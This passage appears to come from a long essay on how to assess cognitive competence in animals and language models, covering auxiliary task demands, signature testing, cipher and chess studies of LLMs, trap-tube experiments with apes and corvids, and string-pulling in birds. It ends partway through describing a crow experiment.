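Suppose a model gives "has" a probability of 0.02 after "Every child" and "have" a probability of 0.001, then gives "studied" the same probability in both sentences. The grammatical sentence is twenty times as probable as the other, even if the model picks the wrong one when asked which is grammatical. Across models of different sizes and several sets of sentences, comparing probabilities directly gave different results from asking the model, and often better ones. Hu and Frank concluded that answering a question about grammar was an auxiliary demand that hid what the models could do, particularly the smaller ones.

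The direct comparison also has a weakness, because "every child has" is a more common string of words than "every child have". A model that had only learned which words tend to follow which would also pass. Hu and Frank's result shows that the models' wrong answers were poor evidence of incompetence. But an experimenter would need sentences in which the grammatical version is not also the more familiar one to show that the models had learned subject-verb agreement.

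### What would count against competence?

If researchers can blame every failure on the task, no failure can count against competence. Fletcher and Carruthers fault behavioural-rule explanations for relying on invented rules, and the rich view would then rely on invented excuses in the same way. This is a real danger, since researchers on chimpanzees' theory of mind have regularly attributed failed replications to changes in the experimental setting, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

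Millière and Rathkopf count something as an auxiliary demand only if it makes performance worse and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. Counting can be an auxiliary demand in a test of analogy, as some researchers argue in a dispute over letter puzzles, but not in a test of counting. These conditions are useful only if there is evidence for the demand besides the failure it is supposed to explain away. Researchers therefore need to measure the demand separately and use it to predict where the failure will disappear.

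The excuse for the dogs passes this test. In another 2014 experiment that Voudouris and colleagues cite, Müller, Riemer and two colleagues found that using a container to move the object made dogs perform worse even in visible displacement, where they can see the object go behind the screen, so the container causes trouble even when the dog has nothing to infer. The tokenization explanation is just as easy to check, because it predicts more errors when the groups of digits are out of line and fewer when the same numbers are split so that the groups match. Similarly, some apes avoided a trap when they could pull the food towards them but not when they had to push it away.

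Melanie Mitchell's group encountered this problem in visual puzzles, where a model has to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she reports that models sometimes stated the intended rule but produced the wrong grid because they had misjudged its dimensions. An experimenter can test whether a model can judge the dimensions by asking for them alone. If it answers correctly and still gets the grid wrong, misjudged dimensions do not explain the error.

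Removing a task demand can also supply the ability being tested. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching subjects to verbs in sentences with nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. They also handled deeper nesting than the people had faced. A sceptic could still say that the examples taught the models the task, but should not expect this result if the examples taught only a surface pattern.

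A failure does count against competence if it persists after researchers remove the demand they suspect of causing it. A chimpanzee that understands false beliefs should predict that a rival will look for food where the rival wrongly thinks it is. Chimpanzees failed a nonverbal test of this that five-year-old children passed. Chimpanzees had shown abilities in competitive tasks that cooperative tasks seemed to hide, so it was reasonable to suspect that they needed a competitive version of the test. Carla Krachun and colleagues gave them one, and they failed again. Call and Tomasello accepted these failures and concluded in 2008 that chimpanzees understand what others want and see, but that there was no evidence that they understand false beliefs.

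## The case for mixed and graded competence

In 2008, Call and Tomasello found no evidence that chimpanzees understand false beliefs, but later experiments have found signs that they do. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues, 2020) reports that chimpanzees look in anticipation towards the place where someone wrongly believes an object to be, even when the chimpanzees know it has gone. They therefore seem to understand false beliefs in tests that measure where they look, but not in tests that measure what they choose. On the mixed view, researchers should work out which parts of an ability an animal has and what it can do with them, rather than decide only whether it has the ability.

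### What the word "association" leaves open

Most people say "butter" when asked for the first word that comes to mind after "bread". The philosopher Mike Dacey uses this example in *Simple Minded* (Dacey, 2015). He thinks "association" means only that one thought tends to bring on the other, whereas on the usual view it is a mental link that explains the answer. The cause might be a direct link, a memory of breakfast or the habit of completing a stock phrase. In *Rethinking associations in psychology* (Dacey, 2016), he calls association a "highly abstract filler term" that many mechanisms could satisfy. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Brown held a similar view two centuries ago, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind*. He argued that an association is the sequence of thoughts itself, and that talk of a link behind it explains nothing.

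If Dacey is right, some standard evidence for associative explanations is weaker than it looks. Blocking, for example, could result from inference as well as from simple association. A person who reasoned that a bell already accounted for the food would also learn little about a light that came on with the bell.

A defender of the lean view can reply that by "association" she means specifically a link that grows or shrinks with surprise, as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. This is fair, but it makes the argument about a particular mechanism, which is what Dacey's view recommends. David Papineau and Cecilia Heyes made a similar point in 2006, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, when they asked for "specific explanations of how animals do specific things" instead of debates about whether animals have some general form of rationality.

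### A profile instead of a verdict

The philosopher Tobias Starzak and the psychologist Russell Gray proposed in 2021 that researchers break causal understanding into parts and measure each one. They build on work by the philosopher James Woodward, who pointed out that children and other species can have some of the abilities that go together in human adults without having the others.

Animals can differ in the kind of causal information they pick up. Some of it is about what makes a difference, as when pressing a switch turns on a light, and some is mechanical, such as whether one object touches or supports another. In one experiment, chimpanzees chose among tools for reaching food. Woodward thinks they understood that the tool had to touch the food, but not what else was needed for it to bring the food closer.

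Animals can differ in what they learn from. An animal might learn from its own actions, from watching others act, or from events that nobody caused, such as wind shaking fruit from a tree. New Caledonian crows can judge an object's weight from how it moves in a breeze, but they show no ability to imitate other crows.

Integration is the ability to combine information of different kinds or from different sources. In one study, two-year-olds learned that one event predicted another but did not use this knowledge to cause the second event themselves.

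Finally, animals differ in how flexibly they use what they know. The piping plover, a small shorebird, combines many cues to decide whether another animal is a predator, but its only response to a predator is to pretend that its wing is broken.

Starzak and Gray score sources, integration and flexibility from 0 to 1, and average more specific scores to get each figure. An invented bird, with a score for kinds of information added, might look like this:

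| Dimension | Specific scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of information | What makes a difference 1; mechanical relations 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Sources | Its own actions 1; other birds' actions 0; natural events 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integration | Combining kinds of information 0.8; combining sources 0 | 0.4 |
| Flexibility | Adjusting a learned solution 0.9; using it for a new goal 0.3; solving a new problem without trial and error 0 | 0.4 |

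This bird would appear to understand causes in an experiment that let it try a lever for itself, but not in one that required it to copy another bird. The profile explains both results.

Real animals are just as uneven in their abilities. Bräuer and colleagues note that captive chimpanzees often match children on physical problems, but that apes without extensive experience of people don't reliably follow a pointing finger to hidden food, though domesticated animals can.

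The scoring is the weak part of the proposal. Starzak and Gray admit that nobody yet knows how to turn behaviour into comparable numbers, although they think standardised test scores could help. Averages also hide differences, since the invented bird gets 0.5 for sources and so would a bird that learned moderately well from all three. A set of scores only describes an animal unless some of the scores predict others. If flexibility is a single trait, animals that are good at adjusting a learned solution should also tend to be good at using it for new goals. Starzak and Gray accept that this may be false.

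### Testing for signatures

Filling in a profile requires experiments that show how an animal solves a problem. In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) contrast success testing with signature testing. Success testing checks whether the animal or machine can solve the problem, but several mental processes can produce the same behaviour. Signature testing looks for a pattern of errors, limits and biases, called a signature, that is expected from one process but not from its rivals.

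Suppose two children both know that 3 × 8 is 24. One adds eights and the other has memorised the multiplication table. A success test wouldn't distinguish them, but their mistakes on other products could. The child who adds should make more mistakes on 9 × 8 than on 3 × 8, because it takes more additions and she could slip on any of them. The child who memorised the table should make most mistakes on the products she has practised least, whatever their size. A third child might recite the products she knows well and add for the rest, and her mistakes would show both patterns.

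Transfer tests can serve as signature tests if researchers predict and study the whole pattern of results, as Müller and colleagues did with dogs.

### Separating three influences on a language model

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) studied what affects how well GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 decode shift ciphers using a chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer. GPT-4 had already shown a bias towards probable text on this task. The researchers varied how probable the answer was, how common the shift was online and how many steps it took to decode. A shift of 13 was especially useful because it is the most common online, where people use it to hide spoilers, but also takes the most steps.

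The researchers encoded seven-letter words at all 25 possible shifts. The words ranged from ordinary ones such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". The prompt gave a worked example and asked the model to decode one letter at a time. Each process that the model might be using predicted a different pattern:

| Process | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact use of the rule | 100 per cent at every shift |
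| Step-by-step reasoning with occasional slips | Lower when there are more steps |
| Memorisation | Highest at the most common shift, 13 |
| Preference for probable text | Higher for ordinary words than for nonsense |

A solver can undo a shift of n by moving each letter back n places or forward 26 − n places, so the smallest number of steps per letter is min(n, 26 − n). If the solver takes the shorter route and each step has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance of decoding all seven letters correctly is 0.99 raised to the power 7 × min(n, 26 − n). That chance falls from 93 per cent at a shift of 1 to 43 per cent at 12 and a low of 40 per cent at 13, then rises back to 93 per cent at 25.

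GPT-4's accuracy did fall from a shift of 1 to a shift of 12 and recover at the highest shifts, but it jumped at 13. It was also much higher for ordinary words. To check that these effects were separate, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a correct answer:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁(log probability of the answer) + b₂(frequency of the shift) + b₃ min(n, 26 − n) + controls

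Here p is the chance that GPT-4 is right, and a and the b's are estimated from the data. Each of the three factors had a clear effect of its own.

GPT-4's written working shows where each influence entered. These are the results for 100 words of each type:

| Shift and type of word | All written letters correct | Final answer correct | Final answer correct despite wrong letters |
|---|---|---|---|
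| 4, ordinary | 26 | 53 | 34 |
| 4, nonsense | 21 | 8 | 1 |
| 13, ordinary | 16 | 70 | 55 |
| 13, nonsense | 16 | 26 | 19 |

GPT-4 decoded all the letters correctly about as often for nonsense as for ordinary words, so its bias toward probable text mainly affected the last step, when it put the letters together. A model that has written S, T, A and Z may still answer "stay", which is correct if the Z was an error but wrong if the answer was "staz". GPT-4 got the letters right less often at a shift of 13 than at a shift of 4, as expected if more steps lead to more errors, but it got the final answer right more often. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that, at this familiar shift, GPT-4 could also use what it had memorised to go straight from the coded word to the answer.

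GPT-4's mistakes in the letters are good evidence that it was carrying out a procedure, however unreliably. To undo a shift of 20, it could go back 20 places or forward 6, but it sometimes went back 6, as if it had mixed up the two methods. That error is hard to explain as recall. Writing out the decoded letters also affected the result. When the researchers told GPT-4 to write an asterisk in place of each one, it did about as badly as with no working.

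GPT-4 was nearly perfect when the same task used numbers instead of letters. So it could do the arithmetic, but how reliably it did so depended on the form of the problem. An exact reasoner would not show that difference, and a model that had only memorised decoded messages should not have done so well with the numbers.

### The same influences in newer models

GPT-4 is now an old model, but the same influences appeared in OpenAI's later model o1. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1's accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. The advantage of common tasks had almost disappeared, but it returned when the tasks were harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into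 reverse order.

Chess allows a similar comparison in more recent models, because its rules are the same in familiar and unfamiliar positions. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) used 500 well-known opening positions, 500 positions reached by random moves and 500 with randomly placed pieces. With its extended reasoning turned off, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed illegal moves in 2.2 per cent of the openings, 17 per cent of the positions reached by random moves and 72 per cent of those with randomly placed pieces. Some of these were notation errors, since 14.4 per cent of Claude's answers overall were in an invalid format and counted as illegal. But Gemini 3 Flash made few such errors, and its rate of illegal moves still rose from 0.2 to 8.2 to 51.6 per cent across the three sets.

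The researchers also let GPT-5 reason more. The average loss from its moves, measured with a chess engine, fell by 77 per cent in the openings and 65 per cent in the scattered positions. Pleiss and colleagues suspect that reasoning mainly amplifies memory, because each token GPT-5 wrote brought a smaller relative improvement in unfamiliar positions. This doesn't follow, because a solver that really was reasoning would also need more working where it had less to remember, and GPT-5 wrote about 17,000 tokens for a scattered position and 3,400 for an opening. The large improvement in the scattered positions, which almost certainly appear in no chess book, is better evidence that the working did more than retrieve known moves.

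*From Small to Large* (2026) found that twelve models scored an average of 7.4 percentage points higher on multiple-choice medical questions they could reconstruct from memory than on those they could not. Memorisation may not account for the whole gap, since widely copied questions may also be easier. The study also compared larger and smaller models from each of six providers. The larger model was less able than usual to reconstruct the questions that only it got right, so better memory of the test doesn't explain its advantage.

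### Can a mixture explain any result?

Critics of the mixed view can object that some blend of memory and reasoning will fit any pattern of results. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to a share m of familiar problems and solves a share r of all other problems by reasoning. Its accuracy should be r on new problems and m + (1 − m)r on familiar ones. If it scores 50 per cent on new problems and 80 per cent on familiar ones, then r is 0.5 and m is 0.6. If it scores 20 and 80 per cent, r is 0.2 and m is 0.75. Any two scores will fit as long as the model does at least as well on familiar problems as on new ones, so the fit is not evidence that the model combines memory and reasoning.

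The mixture also makes another testable prediction. Suppose the model with r = 0.5 and m = 0.6 makes reasoning errors at random, with the same chance at every step. Doubling the number of steps should cut r to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and leave m unchanged. Accuracy should fall to 25 per cent on new problems and to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7, or 70 per cent, on problems as familiar as the original ones. If both scores stay the same, or both collapse, this mixture is wrong.

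Estimated proportions of reasoning and memorisation are not enough to show that competence is mixed if they come from the same results they are meant to explain. *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It* (2025) estimates that a model's most stable strategies on hard multiple-choice questions were 40 to 50 per cent reasoning and 30 to 40 per cent memorisation, with guessing making up the rest. But a method that divides all answers among three strategies will always return three proportions, whether or not the model combines those strategies.

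*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a test that could expose a wrong estimate of how much a model relies on memory. The researchers had noticed that models sometimes solved mathematics problems without written working, which could mean that they had computed the answers internally or memorised them. If a small edit changes a problem's meaning, a model that reasons should change its answer, while a model that relies on memory should keep the old one. If a paraphrase preserves the meaning, the first model should still give the same answer, but the second may fail. Someone who thinks memory supplies 30 per cent of a model's answers can therefore predict that the model will give the old answer to about 30 per cent of the edited problems.

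## Trap-tube experiments and what animals carry over to new traps

Animal researchers make similar changes to their apparatus. They can turn a trap upside down, so that it looks much the same but no longer catches anything, or cut a trap into a table, so that it looks new but works the same way. An animal that has learned how the trap works should ignore it in the first case and still avoid it in the second. Since 1994, experimenters have used an apparatus called the trap-tube to test whether any animal does both.

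### The tube and the rules that solve it

A trap-tube is a clear horizontal tube, open at both ends. A hole halfway along its floor opens into a closed pocket below the tube. The experimenter puts a piece of food just to the left or right of the hole and gives the animal a stick. If the food is on the left, the animal has to insert the stick at the right end, so that the stick crosses the hole and pushes the food out at the left. If it inserts the stick at the left end, it pushes the food into the pocket and loses it.

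Because the hole is in the middle, the food is always nearer to one end. An animal can therefore succeed every time by putting the stick in at the end farther from the food, without looking at the trap at all. It can also succeed by pushing the food away from the trap, whatever the trap does, or by keeping food away from holes in the floor. Or it may understand that unsupported food falls and that the pocket stops the food from coming out. On altered versions of the problem, these four solutions lead to different choices:

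| What the animal relies on | Trap moved towards one end | Trap upside down | Trap in a table | Two holes, one with no bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting at the end farther from the food | Wrong | Still moves food away from the trap | Chance | Chance |
| Moving food away from the trap | Right | Still moves food away from the trap | Chance | Chance |
| Keeping food away from holes in the floor | Right | No need to avoid the trap | Right | Chance |
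| Knowing that unsupported food falls | Right | No need to avoid the trap | Right | Right |

### Capuchins and chimpanzees

Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli gave the tube to four capuchin monkeys in 1994. *Tubes, tables and traps* (Martin-Ordas, Call and Colmenares, 2008) reports that only one had solved it after 120 trials. Visalberghi and Limongelli then turned the tube over, so that the pocket was on top and the floor was unbroken. The monkey could now have pushed the food out of either end, but she kept pushing it away from the pocket. They concluded that she had learned where to put the stick without understanding what the trap did.

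In another version, the experimenters moved the trap towards one end and put the food between the trap and the middle of the tube, so that the shorter way out led over the hole. The monkey got the food in only 20 per cent of trials, when guessing would have got it in about half. A score this low means that she was still following a rule of starting at the end farther from the food, which now sent the food into the trap.

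Limongelli, Visalberghi and a colleague tested five chimpanzees on the trap tube in 1995, and two solved it. When the trap was off centre, one of these two made one mistake, on the first attempt, and the other made three in 30 trials. So they weren't relying on distance alone. But they could have been pushing the food away from the trap without knowing why, and the early mistakes mean they may have started with the distance rule and quickly learned another.

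Daniel Povinelli and a colleague tested four more chimpanzees. Only one, Megan, learned to avoid the trap. When the trap was upside down, she still started at the end farther from the food in 39 of 40 trials. In his book *Folk Physics for Apes* (2000), Povinelli argued that chimpanzees learn which events go together but don't explain them by things they can't see, such as gravity or force.

Povinelli also built the trap-table, a flat surface with two lanes. Each lane had a piece of food with a rake already in place behind it. One lane had a hole between the food and the chimpanzee, and the other had a painted rectangle of the same size. The chimpanzee only had to pull the rake in the lane without the hole, but just one of the six chimpanzees did so above chance across all the test trials.

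### People and the harmless trap

The upside-down trap is a good test only if someone who understands traps would stop avoiding a harmless one. Psychologists at the University of Redlands in California checked this in 2005 by giving ten undergraduates plastic tubes with a chocolate inside. The students never lost a chocolate that they could have saved. When the traps were upside down and the chocolate was nearer to one end, they pushed it out by the shorter way, which led away from the trap, in 36 of 40 trials, much as Megan had done. When the chocolate was exactly in the middle, they used each end equally often, so they had chosen the shorter way to save effort, not to avoid the trap.

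Megan's behaviour is therefore what one would expect from a chimpanzee that understood traps and wanted her food quickly. She lost nothing by avoiding a harmless trap, so she had no reason to stop. The capuchin's failure with the off-centre trap is much better evidence of a simple rule, because she lost the food by following it.

The Redlands psychologists also showed 19 students drawings of a trap-table with the hole out of the food's path. Fifteen students in one case and 16 in another chose the lane without a hole, and most explained that the food would be safer there. Povinelli's chimpanzees had shown no clear preference in the same two situations. Avoiding a harmless hole is therefore not a reliable sign of ignorance, since by that measure the students would understand holes less well than the chimpanzees.

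Ignoring the upside-down trap doesn't prove understanding either. One of six woodpecker finches learned to get food from a trap-tube and stopped avoiding the trap when the trap was upside down. But Martin-Ordas and colleagues point out that even in successful trials, the finch put its tool into each side several times. It was probably adjusting its actions as it watched the food move, rather than predicting where the food would go.

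### Rooks and the two-trap tube

In *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus* (2006), Seed, Tebbich, Emery and Clayton replaced the upside-down trap with a tube that had two traps in its floor. Only one trap kept the food, so the bird lost the food whenever it chose wrong. In one version, food slid across the top of the harmless trap, and in another it dropped through and the bird could pick it up from below. Seven of eight rooks, birds of the crow family that don't use tools in the wild, solved their first version, and all seven then solved the other.

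These two versions still shared visible features, including black discs, so a rook could have succeeded by avoiding one of those features. Seed's team therefore made two more versions, so that the birds couldn't rely on any single visual feature throughout. The changes included adding stoppers and altering the trap's position relative to the surface below. Six of the seven rooks failed, but one female solved both versions. The team suggested that she might have extracted a general rule without necessarily understanding unseen forces.

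Luck is an unlikely explanation for her success. If a guessing bird had a 5 per cent chance of passing each test, it would pass both 0.25 per cent of the time, and at least one bird in a group of seven would do so in 1.7 per cent of experiments. But she could have learned the new versions quickly instead of understanding them from the start.

Martin-Ordas and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which Sabine Tebbich's team gave seven rooks the original single-trap problem. Three solved it, but none of them passed either of two new transfer tests. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because if one rook in seven can transfer the solution, a group of three will include no such bird 63 per cent of the time. The single trap may also have made transfer less likely, because the birds could succeed by using distance or position and had no reason to learn what the trap did.

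### Great apes on a tube and a platform

Martin-Ordas and colleagues tested transfer in 20 great apes: chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. In one task, the apes used a stick to pull or push food out of a trap-tube. In the other, the food lay on a platform shaped like an upside-down U from the ape's point of view. The ape had to slide the food sideways from the middle and then down one of the arms to bring it within reach. A hole blocked the way on one side. Both tasks required the ape to move the food away from the hole. Each ape had up to 36 trials per task, and half of the apes began with the tube.

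Of the 20 apes, twelve solved the platform, eight solved the tube, and five solved both. If success at one task were unrelated to success at the other, the expected number solving both would be 20 × 12/20 × 8/20 = 4.8. The correlation between the apes' scores on the two tasks was also close to zero, at 0.13.

In an experiment this small, chance variation can hide a connection between performance on the tube and on the platform. An ape needed 25 correct choices out of 36 to count as having solved a task, and one that chose correctly 65 per cent of the time would reach that score in only about a third of attempts. But chance can't explain the difference between the chimpanzee Trudi's scores, which were 36 out of 36 on the platform and 21 out of 36 on the tube. A harder tube task doesn't explain it either, because another chimpanzee, Sandra, scored 78 per cent on the tube and 47 per cent on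 the platform.

The simplest explanation is that each ape learned what to do with a particular apparatus. Martin-Ordas and colleagues suggest that an ape may instead understand the trap in each task but not notice that the two problems share a causal structure, so it has to solve the second from the beginning. Both explanations predict poor transfer between tasks, so researchers would need evidence of understanding within a single task to distinguish them.

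Apes do carry something over when the tasks are more alike. In *Barriers and traps*, Martin-Ordas, Jaek and Call gave 22 apes two platforms, one with a trap and one with a barrier that blocked the food. Van Horik and Emery report that apes with earlier experience of either obstacle did better than apes that had begun with a clear platform. The apes may have learned a general lesson about obstacles, or only to look for one before moving the food.

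### New Caledonian crows and the two holes

The most impressive transfer came from New Caledonian crows, which make hooked tools in the wild. *Folk Physics for Crows?* (Taylor, 2020) reviews these experiments, which Taylor and his colleagues published in 2009. Three of six crows learned to pull food out of a trap-tube without losing it down the hole. They still succeeded after the researchers removed the hole's blue rim and other irrelevant features. When the tube was upside down, with the hole in its ceiling, they no longer preferred either end. They then solved the trap-table, which looked quite different from the tube.

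These results rule out several of the simpler explanations. Crows that avoided anything near the blue rim should have had trouble without it, and crows that moved food away from any hole should have kept doing so when the hole was in the ceiling. Ordinary stimulus generalisation also poorly explains success on the table, because the table looked so little like the tube.

But van Horik and Emery object that every crow tried the tube before the table, so it is unclear whether the tube taught them anything. The three successful birds may simply have been better at such problems. Taylor's team had given the table to eight crows with no experience of the tube, and none did better than chance in 20 trials. The chance that all eight would fail is 1 in 256 if half of all crows could solve the table without help, but 1 in 10 if only a quarter could. The result makes transfer more likely but doesn't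 prove it. Giving half the crows the table first would have tested it directly.

The same three crows failed when the tube had two holes in its floor. One hole had a base that trapped the food, and the other had no base, so food would fall through. Avoiding holes didn't help, because there was one in each direction. A crow that understood why the first trap had kept its food should have checked what was under each hole and chosen the one with no base.

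The crows seem to have learned to keep food away from holes in the floor. This rule is general enough to work on both a tube and a table, but it doesn't apply to a hole in the ceiling. In the terms of Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, it concerns a first-order relation between food and floor, which a crow can see, rather than a higher-order relation such as support against gravity. A crow can learn that food disappears at a gap without knowing that food falls.

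Another experiment that Taylor reviews fits this explanation. Crows learned to release food by pushing down a platform with their beaks. When the experimenters moved the platform out of reach, some crows dropped objects onto it. Only heavy objects could push it down, but none of these crows preferred them. They seem to have learned that something had to touch the platform, but not that it had to press hard enough.

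The failure with two holes has other possible explanations. Successful crows had a strong habit of avoiding holes, and they now had to pull food towards one. They might also have known that food falls but not realised that they could get it back. An experimenter could check this by letting them collect food that had dropped through an open hole before testing them with two holes. Taylor says there is no evidence that these crows reason about unobservable causes such as gravity, but thinks it is too early to conclude that they can't. He proposes testing them first on hidden objects, then on hidden causes such as a person behind a screen, and finally on gravity, changing as little as possible between tests.

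### Pulling, pushing and using fingers

In the original tube, the animal had to push the food away from itself, which primates find difficult when they want to eat it. In *How great apes perform on a modified trap-tube task*, Mulcahy and Call (2006) gave ten apes a tube in which they could push the food away or rake it towards themselves. Nine preferred to rake. Two orangutans and a chimpanzee avoided the trap when it worked but not when it was upside down. All three failed when they had to push the food.

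Pushing may have been an auxiliary demand that hid what these apes knew about traps, or the apes may have learned a raking routine that required very little knowledge of traps. Martin-Ordas and colleagues found that apes also preferred raking in a tube with no trap, raking in about 65 per cent of trials and pushing in 18 per cent. This shows that the preference doesn't depend on a trap, but it doesn't prove that pushing interferes with an ape's choices.

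*Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool-Use is Removed* (Seed, Call and colleagues) measured the effect of tool use more directly. Eight chimpanzees were given a version of the two-trap problem that needed no tool, and all eight learned to avoid the trap in 40 to 100 trials. Only three of the nine chimpanzees in the two early studies had learned to do so with a stick. Only one of the eight passed two transfer tests that had no visual cue in common, much as one of the seven rooks had.

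Seed and colleagues then gave a new trap task to 15 chimpanzees, seven of which had experience of the earlier one. About half of each group used a tool and the rest did not. Both tool use and earlier experience affected how well the chimpanzees did. Tools therefore make the trap problem harder for chimpanzees, which is the kind of independent evidence needed to blame failures on auxiliary demands. The effect of experience suggests that the chimpanzees carried something over from one apparatus to the next. The researchers concluded that the chimpanzees had learned about what the parts of the apparatus did, and had not merely treated them as arbitrary cues.

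How an animal uses a tool can affect its performance as much as whether it needs one. Girndt, Meier and Call (2008), in *Task constraints mask great apes' ability to solve the trap-table task*, tested 37 apes on Povinelli's table. With two rakes already in place, the apes failed, as Povinelli's chimpanzees had. When they had one tool and could choose where to put it, about 80 per cent chose correctly on the first trial, so they can't have learned this from the test. But an ape that disliked reaching across a hole would have made the same choice, so first-trial success doesn't show why the apes chose correctly.

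In *Assessing Generalization Within and Between Trap Tasks in the Great Apes*, Martin-Ordas and Call (2009) tried to find out what apes were avoiding. They gave eight apes that had already solved a trap-tube another one that looked the same but had no hole leading into the pocket. Four of them no longer avoided the trap significantly more often than chance. This is weak evidence that these apes had been attending to the hole, because two of the four still avoided the fake trap in 24 of 36 trials, one trial short of significant avoidance. The other four clearly went on avoiding it, which, as with the students, is hard to interpret because avoiding it did them no harm.

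A second experiment in the same paper is more informative, because the apes didn't have to move any food. An experimenter hid food under one of two upside-down cups, then dragged one cup across an open hole and the other across a hole with a transparent cover. Food under the first cup would have fallen, so the food had to be under the second. On the first trial, 22 of 31 apes chose that cup. Only 11 of 31 chose the cup with the food when both holes had opaque covers, so the apes weren't picking up an accidental cue from the way the experimenter hid it. They also did no better than chance when the experimenter uncovered the hole only after moving the cups, so they weren't just avoiding a cup near a hole.

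Martin-Ordas and Call argue against the possibility that apes dislike anything that has passed over a hole. They cite another experiment by Seed's team, in which chimpanzees avoided a trap that kept the food but pushed food into one that released it. The New Caledonian crows had failed to make that distinction. The cup experiment is therefore good evidence that apes know something about what holes do to objects moving over them.

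That knowledge was of limited use on other apparatus. Martin-Ordas and Call compared the apes' scores on the cup task with their scores on earlier tasks. Apes that did well with the cups also tended to do well on the trap-table (correlation 0.49), but cup scores were almost uncorrelated with scores on the trap-tube (0.04) and the platform (0.01), even though knowing that food falls through holes could have helped an ape on all of these tasks.

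## String-pulling: planned in advance or guided by feedback

Most animals that learned to avoid a trap needed dozens of trials, which gave them time to learn a cue. Some birds solve another old problem, string-pulling, within a minute of first seeing it. A piece of meat hangs on a string from a perch, out of the bird's reach. The bird leans over, pulls up a length of string with its beak, steps on the string to keep the meat from dropping, and lets go with its beak to pull again. Researchers have given string problems to more than 160 species of birds and mammals (Jacobs and Osvath, 2015, *The string-pulling paradigm in comparative psychology*).

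Until fairly recently, some researchers treated this pull-and-step sequence as a "gold standard" sign of advanced cognition (Smith and Colbert-White, 2023, *Raptors’ Natural History Influences Their Response to the String-Pull Task*). These researchers reasoned that a bird that succeeds at once has had no time to learn the solution, so it must have worked it out beforehand.

### Heinrich's ravens

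The biologist Bernd Heinrich made this case for ravens in *An Experimental Investigation of Insight in Common Ravens* (Heinrich, 1995). He used a dictionary definition of insight, "the power or act of seeing into a situation". In a passage quoted in *The irreconcilability of insight* (2024), he argued that researchers can show insight indirectly, by ruling out learning and inborn responses.

*On the origins of physical cognition in corvids* (Jacobs, 2017) describes Heinrich's observation that ravens three to four months old pecked and yanked at a string with food on it but never got the food. When Heinrich tested them again two years later, most pulled the food up immediately, although they had not seen food on a string in the meantime. They can't have practised the whole sequence, but they may have practised its parts, since many birds hold food down with a foot and some pull in twigs to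 get at berries.

Heinrich and Bugnyar (*Testing Problem Solving in Ravens*, 2005) repeated the experiment with young ravens and kept fear of the string, competition and copying from affecting the results. The ravens first tried several other ways to reach the meat. Then five of the six suddenly performed the full string-pulling sequence.

Those five also passed a less intuitive test, in which the string ran up over a support and back down to the meat, so a raven had to pull down to raise the food. Ravens that were used to string but had never pulled up meat failed this test. Heinrich and Bugnyar concluded that the successful birds may have had some understanding of how string, food and their own bodies affected one another. But the failures are evidence against insight, because a raven that could work out what pulling does should not have needed practice pulling up meat.

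### How each pull could reward the next

Taylor, Medina and colleagues (2010), in *An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling*, proposed an explanation that involves no planning. A hungry bird takes an interest in the string and tugs it. The meat rises, and seeing it come closer rewards the tug. The meat falls back if the bird lets go, but if the bird happens to step on the string, the meat stays in place, and seeing that rewards the step. The bird then pulls again from a better position and is rewarded in the same way. This is operant conditioning within seconds, before the bird has eaten anything. Taylor and colleagues call the process a perceptual-motor feedback cycle. *Young children do not require perceptual-motor feedback to solve Aesop’s Fable tasks* mentions a similar proposal for crows that drop stones into water to bring floating food within reach.

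First-trial success is weaker evidence against learning in string-pulling than in most tests, because a single trial contains several pulls and the bird sees the result of each one. A raven that gets the meat on its first trial may have learned how from the result of its first pull.

The feedback account has to explain why so few species solve the problem quickly, even though all the birds tested can learn by operant conditioning. Adult greenfinches and canaries failed in earlier studies, and only 6 per cent of goldfinches and 35 per cent of siskins succeeded within an hour, although both species hold food with their feet. Taylor and colleagues suggest that parrots and the crow family, which have larger associative brain areas, are quicker to connect what they see with what they do. This is plausible, but they proposed it to explain known differences, and their experiment did not test it.

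Some failures also have nothing to do with learning speed. When Irene Pepperberg gave the problem to four grey parrots in 2004, two pulled up the food, and the other two, which had been trained to use words, asked the experimenter for it.

The two accounts predict different results when a bird can't see the food properly. If birds have worked out the solution, they know what pulling and stepping do, so experienced birds should perform nearly as well as before and beginners should succeed too. If birds depend on feedback, experience should help only partly, most beginners should fail, and giving beginners a better view should improve their performance.

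### A board with a hole

Taylor and colleagues tested these predictions with 12 wild New Caledonian crows caught on the island of Maré. They put a plywood board under the perch and hung the meat on a 40-centimetre string through a hole 3 centimetres wide. A crow could see the meat only from directly above the hole, where it is hard to judge whether something has moved closer. People have the same difficulty when an object comes straight towards them.

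Four crows had ten trials with an ordinary string before ten trials at the board. Another four started at the board. The last four also started at the board, but a mirror beside it showed the string and meat from the side. These crows had spent two weeks with mirrors in their cages and practised using one to find food.

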